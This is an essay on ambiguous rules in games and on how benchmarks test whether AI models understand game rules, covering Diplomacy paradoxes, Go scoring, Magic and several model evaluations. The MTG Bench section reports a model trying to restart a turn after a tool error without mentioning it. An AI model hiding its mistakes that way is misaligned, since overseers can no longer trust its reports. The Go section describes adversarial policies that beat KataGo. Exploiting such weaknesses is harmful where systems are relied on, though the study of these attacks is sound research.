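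Both results obey every basic rule of the game, and they leave the players in different positions. Kruijswijk treats the rules as equations, which makes it easier to see why. Let C be 1 if the convoy succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let S be 1 if London's support stands and 0 if the army cuts it. Let D be 1 if an attack dislodges the French fleet and 0 if not. The position then gives three equations:

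- C = 1 − D, because the convoy needs its fleet;
- D = S, because England's attack needs its support;
- S = 1 − C, because a successful convoy cuts the support.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives C = C, which is true whether C is 0 or 1. Kruijswijk compares this to x² = 4, which also has two solutions. He notes that the army's own success is not part of the loop, because the army only has to attack London, not capture it, to cut the support.

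Pandin's paradox adds two German fleets. The fleet in Belgium also attacks the English Channel, and the fleet in the North Sea supports it. Under the basic rules, two equally strong attacks on the same place block each other, and the unit already there stays.

Suppose the convoy succeeds. The army cuts London's support, so England's attack falls to 1 while Germany's remains at 2. Germany dislodges the French fleet, and the convoy fails, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that the convoy fails. London's support stands, the two attacks tie at 2, and the French fleet stays in place. Nothing then stops the convoy, so it succeeds, which again contradicts the assumption.

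Only the second equation changes. It becomes D = 1 − S, because Germany now dislodges the fleet exactly when London's support is missing. Substitution gives C = 1 − C, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, just as no real number satisfies x² = −4.

A loop does not always make the rules ambiguous. In a similar position, Kruijswijk gives the attacker a second supporting fleet that nobody attacks. The attack now has a strength of at least 2 even if the convoy cuts the other support, so it always dislodges the convoying fleet. An adjudicator can find such cases by working through the consequences twice, first assuming that one order in the loop fails and then assuming that it succeeds. If only one assumption agrees with its consequences, that is the correct result. If both do, or neither does, the adjudicator needs an extra rule, which Kruijswijk calls the backup rule. A program that applies the backup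 rule to every loop will get some unambiguous cases wrong.

Paradoxes can occur in ordinary play. *Think you’re a good Diplomacy adjudicator?*, an essay by a player, starts from a four-unit paradox in a real game, which the rulebook turned out to cover, then constructs larger ones that the rulebook does not cover. In one, three convoys around Britain form a loop in which each disrupts the next if it succeeds. If the first convoy succeeds, the second fails, so the third succeeds and disrupts the first. Assuming that the first fails also leads to a contradiction, so no result is consistent. A loop of four such convoys has two consistent results, in which alternate convoys succeed.

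The Alexandrian reserves the word "ambiguity" for unclear wording and calls these cases paradoxes. The distinction is useful when repairing the rules because better wording can fix a vague term, but even perfectly worded rules can contain a paradox, which can only be fixed by adding or changing a rule.

### Rival rulings on the convoy paradox

Under the 1971 rulebook, a convoyed army could not cut support for an attack on the fleet convoying it. This rule settles the four-unit paradox in England's favour, but it does not cover two convoyed armies that each threaten to cut support for an attack on the other's fleet.

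The 1982 rulebook went further and said that a convoyed army could not cut support for any action in a body of water that contained a convoying fleet. This covered the pair of convoys but also changed the result in positions without any loop. In The Diplomatic Pouch's example, a French fleet in the Mid-Atlantic is convoying an army, with support from another French fleet in Spain. England attacks the Mid-Atlantic fleet with a strength of 2, and an Italian army attacks Spain by a safe convoy. The Italian army cuts the support under the older rule, so England dislodges the fleet, but under the 1982 rule the support stands and the fleet survives.

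France could therefore order a convoy just to protect its fleet. In *Convoy Paradoxes*, Kruijswijk considers this unfair and the term "convoying fleet" vague. A fleet might count as convoying as soon as it has the order, or only when a matching army exists and the rest of the route is intact.

The Szykman rule, named after Simon Szykman, applies only when a convoy creates a paradox. The adjudicator treats the convoy as failed and resolves every other order normally. Under an older proposal called "All Hold", every unit involved in the paradox stays where it is. Torsten Bille and The Alexandrian each proposed first testing the convoy without the army's attack. If the convoy survives this test, the army gets through, even if its attack then causes the loss of the fleet that carried it. Ken Lowe's program for adjudicating email games checked the convoys in several passes.

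These rulings are easiest to compare when we add one unit to Pandin's paradox, a French army in Yorkshire that supports the attack on London. With this support, the convoyed army is strong enough to take London if it arrives.

| Ruling | Four-unit paradox | Pandin's paradox with the extra French army |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 rule | England takes the Channel | France takes London and keeps the Channel |
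| Szykman rule | England takes the Channel | Nobody moves |
| "All Hold" used alone | Nobody moves | Nobody moves |
| Bille's and The Alexandrian's rules | England takes the Channel | France takes London, Germany takes the Channel |
| Ken Lowe's program | England takes the Channel | Germany takes the Channel, France's army stays in Brest |

The rulings mostly agree on the simple case, the one players are likely to meet, but they give four different results for the harder one. The 1982 result assumes that London's fleet can still give support after France dislodges it, which another rule forbids. This may be why The Alexandrian describes Pandin's paradox as unsolved under the 1982 rules, while The Diplomatic Pouch describes it as solved. The 1982 rule gives a clear answer until the extra French army is added, and then the answer depends on which of the two conflicting rules has priority.

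Rick Desper, another reader who wrote to The Diplomatic Pouch, objected that the Szykman rule has no basis in the rulebook. He argued that a convoy sails only once its route is safe, so the naval battle must already be over when the army arrives. Adding this order of events removes the loop, but it also means that a sunken fleet's support still counts, which many players find absurd.

Kruijswijk's best argument for the Szykman rule is that it has no effect outside a paradox, so new players can learn the game without it and nobody can use it to gain an advantage in an ordinary position. This is a good reason to adopt the rule, but it does not show that the original rules already implied it.

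The dispute ended largely by agreement. Of 298 readers who voted in The Diplomatic Pouch's survey, 216 chose Szykman's proposal and 62 chose a rival based on the 1982 rule. The first version of Szykman's rule treated the convoyed army as if it had been ordered to hold. Units that hold can receive support, so a neighbouring unit could have strengthened an army that had tried to leave. Szykman reworded the rule so that the fleet holds instead. Kruijswijk says he knows of no program written since he published his test cases that uses a different rule for convoy paradoxes.

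### One Go position under three scoring rules

Go has far fewer rules than Diplomacy, but its players do not all count the score in the same way. A game ends when both players pass, often with a few dead stones (ones that could not avoid capture) still on the board. Under both Japanese and Chinese rules, the players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Under Japanese rules, each player then scores the empty points they surround plus the stones they have captured, including the dead stones just removed. Under Chinese rules, each player scores the empty points they surround plus their own stones on the board.

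John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote a shorter set of Go rules that doesn't require players to agree on which stones are dead, so it is convenient for computers. Players score their stones on the board plus any empty area that touches only their colour. Dead stones, which could not escape capture, still count if they are on the board, so players have to capture them before they pass.

A small board shows how much this can matter. On a board of five columns and five rows, Black's stones fill the middle column and White's fill the column to its right. Black surrounds the 10 points on the left, and White surrounds the 5 points on the right. White then places one hopeless stone in the far left corner, and both players pass. Ignoring the bonus that White normally gets for moving second, the scores are:

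| Rules | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 10 points + 1 captured stone = 11 | 5 points | Black by 6 |
| Chinese | 10 points + 5 stones = 15 | 5 points + 5 stones = 10 | Black by 5 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 5 stones = 5 | 5 points + 6 stones = 11 | White by 6 |

Black's best move depends on how the game will be scored. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, White's stone prevents Black from scoring anything on the left, because the empty area there now touches both colours. Black should have used two moves to capture the stone, which would have restored a win by 5. Under Japanese rules, those two moves would have lowered Black's score by 2 points if White had passed each time, because they fill Black's own territory.

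Wang, Gleave and colleagues used this difference in their first successful attack on KataGo. They released the attack in 2022 and later included it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent to secure a small corner and scatter weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo correctly evaluated those stones as capturable, predicted a win, and passed. The opponent also passed, which ended the game. Under the version of Tromp-Taylor rules in use, the weak stones stayed on the board, so KataGo lost.

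This attacking program won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, which is looking ahead at possible replies. It won more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at a nearly superhuman level. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. Under Japanese or Chinese rules, the players would have removed the weak stones and KataGo would have won by a huge margin. The researchers replied that Tromp-Taylor rules are standard in computer Go and that KataGo had trained under a similar version. That version removes enemy stones automatically, but only from areas the owner would keep even if they passed every turn. KataGo had passed before making its areas that safe, which was a mistake under the rules it was set to follow. The reply is correct, but the attack exposed a failure under one scoring rule and was weak evidence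 about how well KataGo plays Go under the rules people normally use.

The researchers then changed KataGo so that it would not pass while it still had moves to make outside its secure territory. This stopped the pass attack, and they trained a second opponent against the modified program. That opponent developed the attack on ring-shaped groups that won more than 97% of games. The attack captures a large group of KataGo's stones outright, so it wins under Japanese, Chinese and Tromp-Taylor rules, and the objection about scoring does not apply to it.

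Later defences have helped only partly. KataGo's developers added ring-shaped positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the program trained on ring-shaped positions, 81% against one trained repeatedly against new attackers, and 78% against one that used a different type of neural network. A designer can remove the pass attack by changing one rule, but the ring attack comes from a weakness in how the programs judge positions.

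### Clear rules whose results no program can always predict

Rules can also determine every step of a game and still leave its outcome impossible to predict in general. Churchill and colleagues proved this for Magic by building a Turing machine out of cards. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads one symbol at a time from a long tape. A fixed table determines which symbol to write in its place and whether to move left or right. Some Turing machines, including theirs, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

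In the Magic version, a row of creatures serves as the tape. Each creature's type, such as Elf or Demon, represents one of 18 symbols, and its toughness represents its distance from the place being read. The creature at that place has a toughness of 2. One step of the computation then works as follows:

1. A player, Alice, casts a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2, which kills that creature.
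2. Its death triggers another card, which creates a new creature. The new creature's type is the symbol to write, and its colour indicates the direction to move.
3. Further spells raise the toughness of the creatures on one side and lower it on the other, which brings the neighbouring creature to a toughness of 2.

The cards that react to each death act as the machine's table. One normally creates a Zombie whenever a Cleric dies, but other cards can permanently change the words "Zombie" and "Cleric" in its text. Churchill and colleagues use many altered copies, one for each line of the table. Another card forces Alice to cast the only card in her hand every turn, and neither player has any decisions left. Alice wins if the machine stops, but if it runs forever, the game is a draw under Magic's rule on endless loops.

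In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible machine and input, whether the machine will eventually stop. It follows that no program can determine the winner of every Magic game, even when both players' moves are all forced. A program can simulate such a game turn by turn and will eventually reach Alice's win if there is one, but if the game never ends, the program may never establish that.

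In this case, the rules determine exactly what happens next at every step, so a result already exists and the difficulty is finding it. An ambiguous case is different because a ruling can settle it by choosing a result.

The proof has little practical effect on tests of AI agents, since nobody would assemble these cards by accident and the machine is very slow. Howe and Churchill (2024) report in *A Programming Language Embedded in Magic* that adding 1 and 1 on the machine took 3,958,876,878 rounds of turns. Their design is much faster, generally completing one instruction per round, but it also needs an elaborate arrangement of cards.

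Blocking, a more ordinary part of Magic, can also be hard to compute. When one player attacks, the other may assign creatures to block, and some cards restrict which blocks are legal. Churchill and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen that checking whether a set of blocks is legal is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst cases as the number of creatures grows. Most real games don't involve such cases, and a rules engine can check their blocks quickly.

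Churchill and colleagues also believe that a program can always calculate the next position after a legal move, provided players write their numbers in binary. They could not prove this because the only method they could see was to examine every card, and more than 20,000 existed at the time.

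## Do models understand the rules or remember the game?

A model can find a good move by reading the rules and working out what they imply for the current position. It can also recall similar positions, or advice about them, from its training data. The difference matters most where rules are unclear or have changed. A model that relies on recall tends to use whichever version of a rule is most common online. In *Diplomacy*, for example, it might judge a convoy by the latest rulebook when the game uses the 1982 one.

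In a familiar game, understanding the rules and remembering past play usually lead to the same move. To tell them apart, researchers change something that should disrupt recall but not understanding, such as the position, the wording of the rules or the game itself.

### Familiar games in disguise

Recall alone can produce good scores. *Generalization or Memorization?* (May 2026) presents KinGPT, a tiny language model that can only solve chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, it beat recent open-source language models trained on chess, a type of model that some researchers had credited with understanding the game. Since a model with no other ability did this well, a high score on such puzzles is weak evidence of understanding.

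Illegal moves in strange positions are better evidence, as *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (January 2026) explains. Human experts rely on familiar arrangements of pieces, so they too would probably choose weaker moves on a randomised board. But the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should slow down on a strange board without breaking them more often. The language models tested did break them, which suggests that they were not applying the rules systematically. However, the paper has no human results on its own boards and relies on a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan, in which replacing the usual chess symbols with letters made people slower but no less accurate.

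*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) makes the same distinction between following the rules in a strange position and finding a new strategy for it. One of its tests is Horde, a chess variant in which White has only pawns.

Researchers can also keep the game and change its description. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, because the nine numbers fit into a square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026), each model played 100 games of each of several disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. The models played about as well as under the usual rules, but their written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game. They had evidently understood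 the disguised rules well enough to identify it, and could then have chosen their moves from memory.

### Questions about rulebooks

In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) asked models 638 questions about five published board games instead of having them play. Their benchmark, LudoBench, is unrelated to *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests decisions in the dice game Ludo. The simplest of the five games is Kingdomino, whose four-page rulebook contains about 35 separate rules by Peper and colleagues' count. The most complicated is Pax Renaissance, with 44 pages and about 247 rules.

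Each question comes with pictures of a game in progress. In Kingdomino, players build a kingdom from tiles, and each connected area of one terrain scores its number of squares multiplied by its number of crowns. A level 1 question might be how many crowns the picture shows, which requires no knowledge of the rules. A level 2 question might be what the kingdom scores, and a level 3 question might be which new tile would add the most points.

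| Level | What the question tests | People | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading the picture | 97% | 63% |
| 2 | Applying the rules to it | 89% | 36% |
| 3 | Finding the best short plan | 82% | 8% |

The models tested range from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so none was released in 2026. The comparison favours the people, three students who had played the games, watched tutorials and always had the rulebook. They reported that reading the rules was not enough for Pax Renaissance and they needed extensive play and group discussion. The models had no practice, and their averages include questions they answered without any rulebook.

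The models answered the questions without the rulebook, with its text, and with images of its pages, so that comparing the scores would show how much they gained from reading it. Text helped every model, but the largest gains, for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were only about 7%. Images helped the GPT and Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered the scores of the two Gemini 2.5 models.

Peper and colleagues then examined GPT-4o's answers to 30 level 2 questions on Pax Renaissance. They checked separately whether it had found the relevant rule and whether its answer was right.

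| Rulebook supplied | Found the relevant rule | Right answer after finding it | Right answer without finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 24 |
| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 2 of 8 |
| Page images | 27 of 30 | 15 of 27 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-4o remembered little about this game, and three of its four correct answers without a rulebook did not come from the relevant rule. Giving it the rule text raised its correct answers from 4 to 16, so it could apply rules it had not memorized. But even with the right rule, it answered incorrectly about 40% of the time.

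Many of those mistakes were in reading the picture. When GPT-4o was asked to count the blue "concessions" on the map, it correctly explained that blue pawns on the borders represent them, but it counted four instead of two. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that it misunderstood the rule. The text condition also made some questions unfair, because converting the rulebook to text removed its icons. For example, one question asks for the name of a symbol that the rulebook identifies only by picture.

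Correct answers can mislead as well. One question asks which king a certain queen can marry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the paper covers only in its appendix, reported that it could not read the list of suitors on the queen's card. It correctly guessed Hungary, apparently influenced by an example in the rulebook.

In a game with no rulebook, a model can also describe a rule correctly without being able to use it. *Guessing Without Momentum* (November 2026) examines LS20, a game whose rules the player has to discover. A key must match a goal in shape, colour and orientation, which allows 96 combinations, and certain floor tiles change the key. In four recorded attempts, the model reached levels 4, 5, 5 and 6. Six of seven people recorded playing the same version completed all seven levels. The model identified the relevant objects and stated plausible rules, but its account was not accurate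 enough to guide its play.

Every question in LudoBench needed one right answer, so Peper and colleagues excluded chance and hidden information and specified how opponents would behave. Two experts wrote the questions and answers. The three students then answered the questions independently, without seeing the experts' answers, and the group discussed every disagreement until all three students and an expert agreed.

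This second opinion showed that the experts' original answers were wrong on 20 of the 157 level 3 questions that the paper analyses. Without it, a model could have lost points for a correct answer. The researchers attributed five disagreements across all levels to ambiguous questions, and many more to people misapplying rules, miscalculating or overlooking a better plan.

The same care limits LudoBench to testing whether models can apply the rules where the rules give a definite answer. It doesn't test whether models notice when the rules give none, which a model acting as game master would have to do.

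### Rules written as logic

Game Description Language (GDL) removes the pictures and the English. Researchers at Stanford created it for competitions in which programs had to play games they had never seen, using only the rules. In tic-tac-toe, the rule "a player may mark any blank square on their turn" looks like this:

```
(<= (legal ?player (mark ?row ?column))
    (true (cell ?row ?column b))
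    (true (control ?player)))
```

The arrow means "if", and a name that starts with a question mark can stand for anything but must stand for the same thing throughout the rule. So marking a square is legal if the square contains b, for blank, and the player has control, meaning it is their turn.

GDL treats anything that the rules do not establish as false. If no rule makes a move legal, it is illegal, so no one needs to make a ruling. After each move, the rules must also establish the contents of every square again, including the squares that did not change. If the designer forgets to write a rule that keeps unmarked squares as they were, those squares vanish from the game after the next move.

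*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, February 2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the GDL rules of 35 games and compared their answers with those of an exact simulator. The table shows how often the answers were completely correct.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
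|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 96% | 84% | 81% | 31% |
| List every legal move | 84% | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| Give the position after five moves | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the position | 65% | 47% | 35% | 10% |

Listing legal moves was harder than carrying one out, because the model has to search for every possibility. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct list only 15% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues also measured partial success by dividing the number of items that the two lists share by the number that appear in either:

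overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a position has 20 legal moves and the model lists 19 of them plus one illegal move, the overlap is 19/21, or 0.90, even though the list is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap for chess was 0.78, so it usually found most of the moves. A player can often manage with most of the legal moves, but a program that enforces the rules needs all of them.

The researchers then tested whether the models relied on familiar names. A model that sees the word "rook" may recall how rooks move without reading the rule. They replaced the names in three ways and repeated the five-move task.

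| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Random strings | 64% | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| "term1", "term2" and so on | 58% | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| Unrelated words, such as "chair" | 52% | 31% | 1% | 0% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still got most positions exactly right under every disguise, but GPT-OSS 120B lost about four-fifths of its successes. Losing access to memorised games can't explain the whole decline. All three disguises hide the game's identity, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did 12 points better with random strings than with unrelated words. The unrelated words must have interfered, probably because their ordinary meanings conflicted with the rules.

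The most revealing mistakes came from a game called "farmers". Its designer had apparently left out two rules under which a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold. The Gemini models played as though those rules were there, and the simulator marked them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention the omission while playing, but pointed it out when the researchers asked directly whether the description contained mistakes. Its reading might have been the sensible ruling among people playing at a table, but it was an error in a test of following the written rules.

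A model can also score low because it formats its answers incorrectly. In the game "battlebrushes", Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30% of the five-move positions right, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got all of them right. Świechowski and colleagues first suggest that complicated interactions in the game made early errors worse. Later they report that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly identified the right facts in this game but put brackets in the wrong places. The brackets are the likelier explanation, given Flash's perfect score.

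### Games that models have not seen

TCG-Bench, the benchmark in *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026), uses a new trading card game similar in spirit to *Magic*. The researchers published the game's engine but kept the 30 test cards private. The model reads the rules and card descriptions when it plays, but the cards should not have been in its training data. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the engine.

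The opponent plays out k random games from each legal move and chooses the move that wins most often, so a higher k makes it stronger. The 17 models won an average of 35.8% of their games when k was 1, 13.1% when it was 5, and 2.5% when it was 1,000. Alrashed and colleagues concluded that the models played worse than a random player, but they have not measured how well people play. *Cards Against Contamination* first appeared in 2025, also with 17 models, and the models it names are from that year or earlier.

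Formatting accounts for some of the poor results. The harness replaced any move that lacked the required tags with a random one. When it instead accepted the last legal move mentioned anywhere in the reply, Qwen3-235B's win rate against the k = 2 opponent rose from about 20% to 33%.

Alrashed and colleagues also contaminated a small model on purpose. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 unrelated ones, and its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. A little exposure to a game can therefore raise a score this much, but the model may not have memorised positions, since the examples may have taught it strategy that would also work in new ones.

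An amateur experiment from late 2025 compared familiar and new games. It paired chess, Go on a small board and Connect Four with invented games of roughly the same complexity. Four OpenAI models, a group of people and a random player each met every other player once at each game, so 15 points were available per game.

| Player | Three classic games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 14 |
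| GPT-4.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5 | 2 |
| People, mostly beginners | 14 | 9.5 |
| Random | 3 | 5 |

The author had expected the models to do better at the classic games, but they did not do so consistently. Remembering a fact about a game did not always help. In one chess game, GPT-5 evidently recalled that a queen and a knight can deliver checkmate together, but it tried for hours to do this without success before winning another way. With so few games, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from memory.

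*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) is much larger and tests newer models. Its generator creates two-player card games with betting by combining elements such as auctions, secret roles and chances to peek at the opponent's hand, and writes a rulebook for each combination. The researchers tried 12,351 random starting points, rejected games that were too long or unbalanced, or that had unreachable rules, and chose 50 varied games from the 2,000 that remained. In one of them, each king in a player's hand takes 3 points off their score at the end, so a habit carried over from poker could hurt a player.

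Nine models played in April and May 2026 and three more in September, for 40,412 matches in total. Each model's rating is its strength in chips per game relative to the average of all twelve, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts the margin between them. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 with +0.64, while Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. The leading models were too close for their order to be certain.

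Comparing models with perfect play is a better test of understanding. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can beat on average over both seats, for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against it. In the 24 games where they could score individual decisions, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's choices were as good as the best available move. The games had just been generated, so the model could not have memorised solutions and must have worked out what the rules implied.

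General experience of card games could still have helped the models. But if they had been winning by recognising poker, their usual ranking should have held best in the games most like simple versions of poker, and Shadarevian and colleagues found no such pattern after accounting for the games' complexity. The ranking also held up in ten new games from the generator, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Across six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the correlation was 0.95.

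In contrast to the older tests, these results show that by September 2026 the best models could learn a small card game from its rulebook and play it almost perfectly. But GENSTRAT gave them a menu of legal actions and an engine to keep track of the game, so they avoided the tasks that were hardest in the GDL study. Most of the 23 unsolved games were too large for the researchers to calculate perfect play. Even among the solved games, the leading models other than GPT-6 Astra made more mistakes in the harder ones.

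### New games have untested rules

Using obscure or newly written games reduces contamination, but nobody has spent years playing them and finding the unclear rules. GENSTRAT's creators and eight language-model auditors compared its 50 rulebooks with the game engine and found defects in 34, even though the generator builds each rulebook from text attached to the parts of the program it describes.

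Thirty-two rulebooks left out some detail of how the engine ran the game. For example, some did not say that an auction prize let the winner look at a random card rather than one of their choice. In 12, the text also said that players would pay for certain hidden actions at the end of the game, but the engine took the chips at once, so an opponent watching the stacks could notice a payment that the rulebook seemed to keep secret. Later checks also found an engine bug that the first audit had missed, affecting about 1% of matches.

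The defects had little effect on the ranking. Shadarevian and colleagues replayed 542 matches with corrected rules, and the models made the same decision 84% to 94% of the time. They repeated their own answers to an identical prompt only slightly more often. The result changed significantly for one of the seven pairs of models tested, possibly because the models themselves had changed since the tournament.

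Both players in the tournament read the same rulebook and each model played both seats, so an unclear rule did not favour either side. But in a test that counts completed objectives or compares models with people, a misleading rule can lower a model's score without lowering anyone else's.

An obscure published game is a compromise. Players of Earthborne Rangers, which Epoch AI chose partly for its obscurity, have had a chance to find problems in the rules, though there are far fewer of them than Magic players. Another option is to change a few rules of an established game. Most existing rulings on the unchanged rules would still apply, but each change can reopen questions that players had settled.

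A game is least contaminated when it is new, but that is also when its rules have been tested least. As people play and discuss it, they find gaps in the rules, but they also produce text on which later models can train. Replacing leaked cards, as Alrashed and colleagues plan to do, removes the contamination, but the new cards then need testing. This is manageable in a small game, since 30 cards form only 435 pairs and a designer can check each one before the agents play.

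## Who enforces the rules during play

A benchmark's designer chooses how the rules are enforced during play, and that choice affects which mistakes the test can reveal. In most benchmarks, a rules engine applies the rules and offers the agent only legal moves. In some, the agent has to follow the rules by itself, and a checker looks for mistakes afterwards. In others, the model under test is the adjudicator and rules on what players try to do.

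### Choosing from a list of legal moves

Mage-bench uses an unmodified copy of XMage to enforce the rules of *Magic*, so even a badly confused agent can't draw an extra card or cast a spell without enough mana. All the models play under the same rules, and nobody has to check the games for illegal play.

When GregorStocks presented the project in February 2026, a commenter called spullara reported having already tried to get models to play Magic without software enforcing the rules, and said even the best ones were "really terrible at it". GregorStocks replied that this was why the project used XMage.

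An engine also makes misunderstandings harder to see, but they can show up in the models' written reasoning. Another commenter, chc4, read what models wrote during mage-bench games and found that they were often wrong about a card's cost or effect, or confused it with another card, yet kept making legal moves and winning. GregorStocks suspected that these games were played before changes to the harness made such mistakes rarer.

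A third commenter, the former competitive player danielvinson, noticed that no player in the games they looked at had started with fewer than seven cards. A player who throws away a poor opening hand starts with one card fewer, and in danielvinson's experience at least one player does this in about 75% of games in Legacy, the format used here. The models probably hadn't confused the "true" and "false" answers to mage-bench's question about the opening hand, because then they would have thrown away their good hands. Poor judgement is a more likely explanation, but the record of moves shows only that each player kept a hand they were allowed to keep.

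Mage-bench's reviewing model is supposed to find such mistakes. GregorStocks agreed with most of its verdicts, but mage-bench's own description calls the analysis "currently pretty unreliable".

*DungeonBench* (Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay, 2026) takes the same approach to *Dungeons & Dragons*, a role-playing game in which players describe what their characters do and a referee, the game master, decides what happens. DungeonBench covers only combat. At each decision the engine lists every legal option, sometimes more than 1,000, and the model picks one. The model can also look up the rules for a spell or check whether a route would expose a character to attack. This removes much of the work of interpreting the rules, but the model still has to choose well.

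In July 2026, five models played 60 fights each. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 83% and GPT-5.5 won 82%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 each won 68%. DeepSeek V4 consulted the rules about six times as often as Claude Opus 4.7, so consulting them more did not by itself bring more wins.

Ismayilov and colleagues sorted the 76 lost fights by how they ended. In 38, the enemy wiped out the party. In 25, the party was almost unhurt but failed an objective or lost a race to one. The other 13 fell in between. This breakdown is more informative than a win rate, but they point out that a loss alone doesn't establish whether the model misunderstood the rules, ignored the objective or was outfought. In a harder test that linked several fights into a day, every model failed the same day with its party intact. They attribute this to a failure to recognise the objective, which is closer to misreading instructions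 than to bad tactics.

DungeonBench also leaves out effects that depend on a game master's ruling. The spell Minor Illusion creates a sound or an image, and its value depends on whether a monster believes it. Wish, in its most open-ended form, can do almost anything the player asks. Both are among the game's best examples of rule ambiguity, and the engine has no general way to resolve them. Other engines have the same limit. Programmers can choose one reading of an unclear rule or exclude the rule, but either way the agent does not have to notice that the rule is unclear.

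A designer could ask the agent which moves it thinks are legal before showing it the list of legal moves. Differences between the agent's answer and the list would reveal some misunderstandings of the rules that go unnoticed when the agent only picks a legal move.

### Keeping to the rules without an engine

MTG Bench, which appeared on the website MTG Auto Deck on June 11, 2026, does not use a rules engine. Its developer argues that a model smart enough to play Magic well is also smart enough to follow the rules unaided. The developer also thinks an engine would improve the worst play but not the overall quality.

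The model plays out a turn with tools that handle only the deck. It can draw the top card, put a card on the bottom or shuffle. It must track everything else itself, including its hand, its mana and the cards in play. Even a common instruction such as "scry 1", which lets a player look at the top card and either leave it there or move it to the bottom, can take several tool calls in the right order. Afterwards, GPT-5.5 checks whether the turn was legal and scores it.

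The developer describes three failures, all by strong models. Claude Opus 4.8 returned a card to the deck when it should not have, then reported the mistake. GPT-5.5 made a mistake with discover, an ability that has a player turn over cards from the top of the deck until a suitable one appears, then put the rest on the bottom. It did not put the rest back, which leaves the deck short of cards and can change every later draw, but it also reported its mistake. Claude Fable 5 made a mistake with a tool and tried to restart the turn without mentioning it, but the later check caught this.

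XMage would have prevented the two card-handling mistakes, so a test built on it would not have revealed them. But letting the model handle the rules mixes rule errors with strategy. Suppose an agent plays two lands in a turn, when the rules normally allow only one, and so casts its best creature a turn early. If the checker misses the extra land, the illegal play looks like good strategy, and if the checker catches it, the agent may lose credit for an otherwise excellent plan.

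This makes the scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 came first with 95.4 and Claude Fable 5 second with 90.3, both at medium reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.8, far below the 68.2 of GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model. Feedbagel's *LLM Benchmark Results* reports that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.6, led the second season of mage-bench, which uses an engine, ahead of GPT-5.2. The versions and tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but Opus 4.8 may have understood Magic well and made careless bookkeeping mistakes. It may also have played in a way that the checker penalized.

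MTG Bench used GPT-5.5, the model that won, to check whether turns were legal. The benchmark's developer found that models were much better at judging whether a turn was legal than at playing a legal one. This is plausible, since the checker has the whole turn in front of it and doesn't need to plan. But if GPT-5.5 misreads a card when playing, it may misread it the same way when checking and miss the error. Spullara, who had also used a model as a judge, found that it helped but was "wrong a lot of the time". *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?*, which describes a small test run in a text adventure, compares two automatic judges that disagreed. It also notes that the model whose results changed most belonged to the same family as one of the judges, but stresses that this isn't proof of bias.

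Checking also gets harder to rely on as agents improve. Suppose a checker catches 80% of illegal turns and wrongly rejects 5% of legal ones. These figures are invented, but they show the effect over 1,000 turns:

| Illegal turns played | Correctly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

Most of the errors reported for the better player are the checker's mistakes. People who play Magic at a table also enforce the rules themselves, but each has an opponent who has a reason to object and can argue immediately.

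### Making the model the adjudicator

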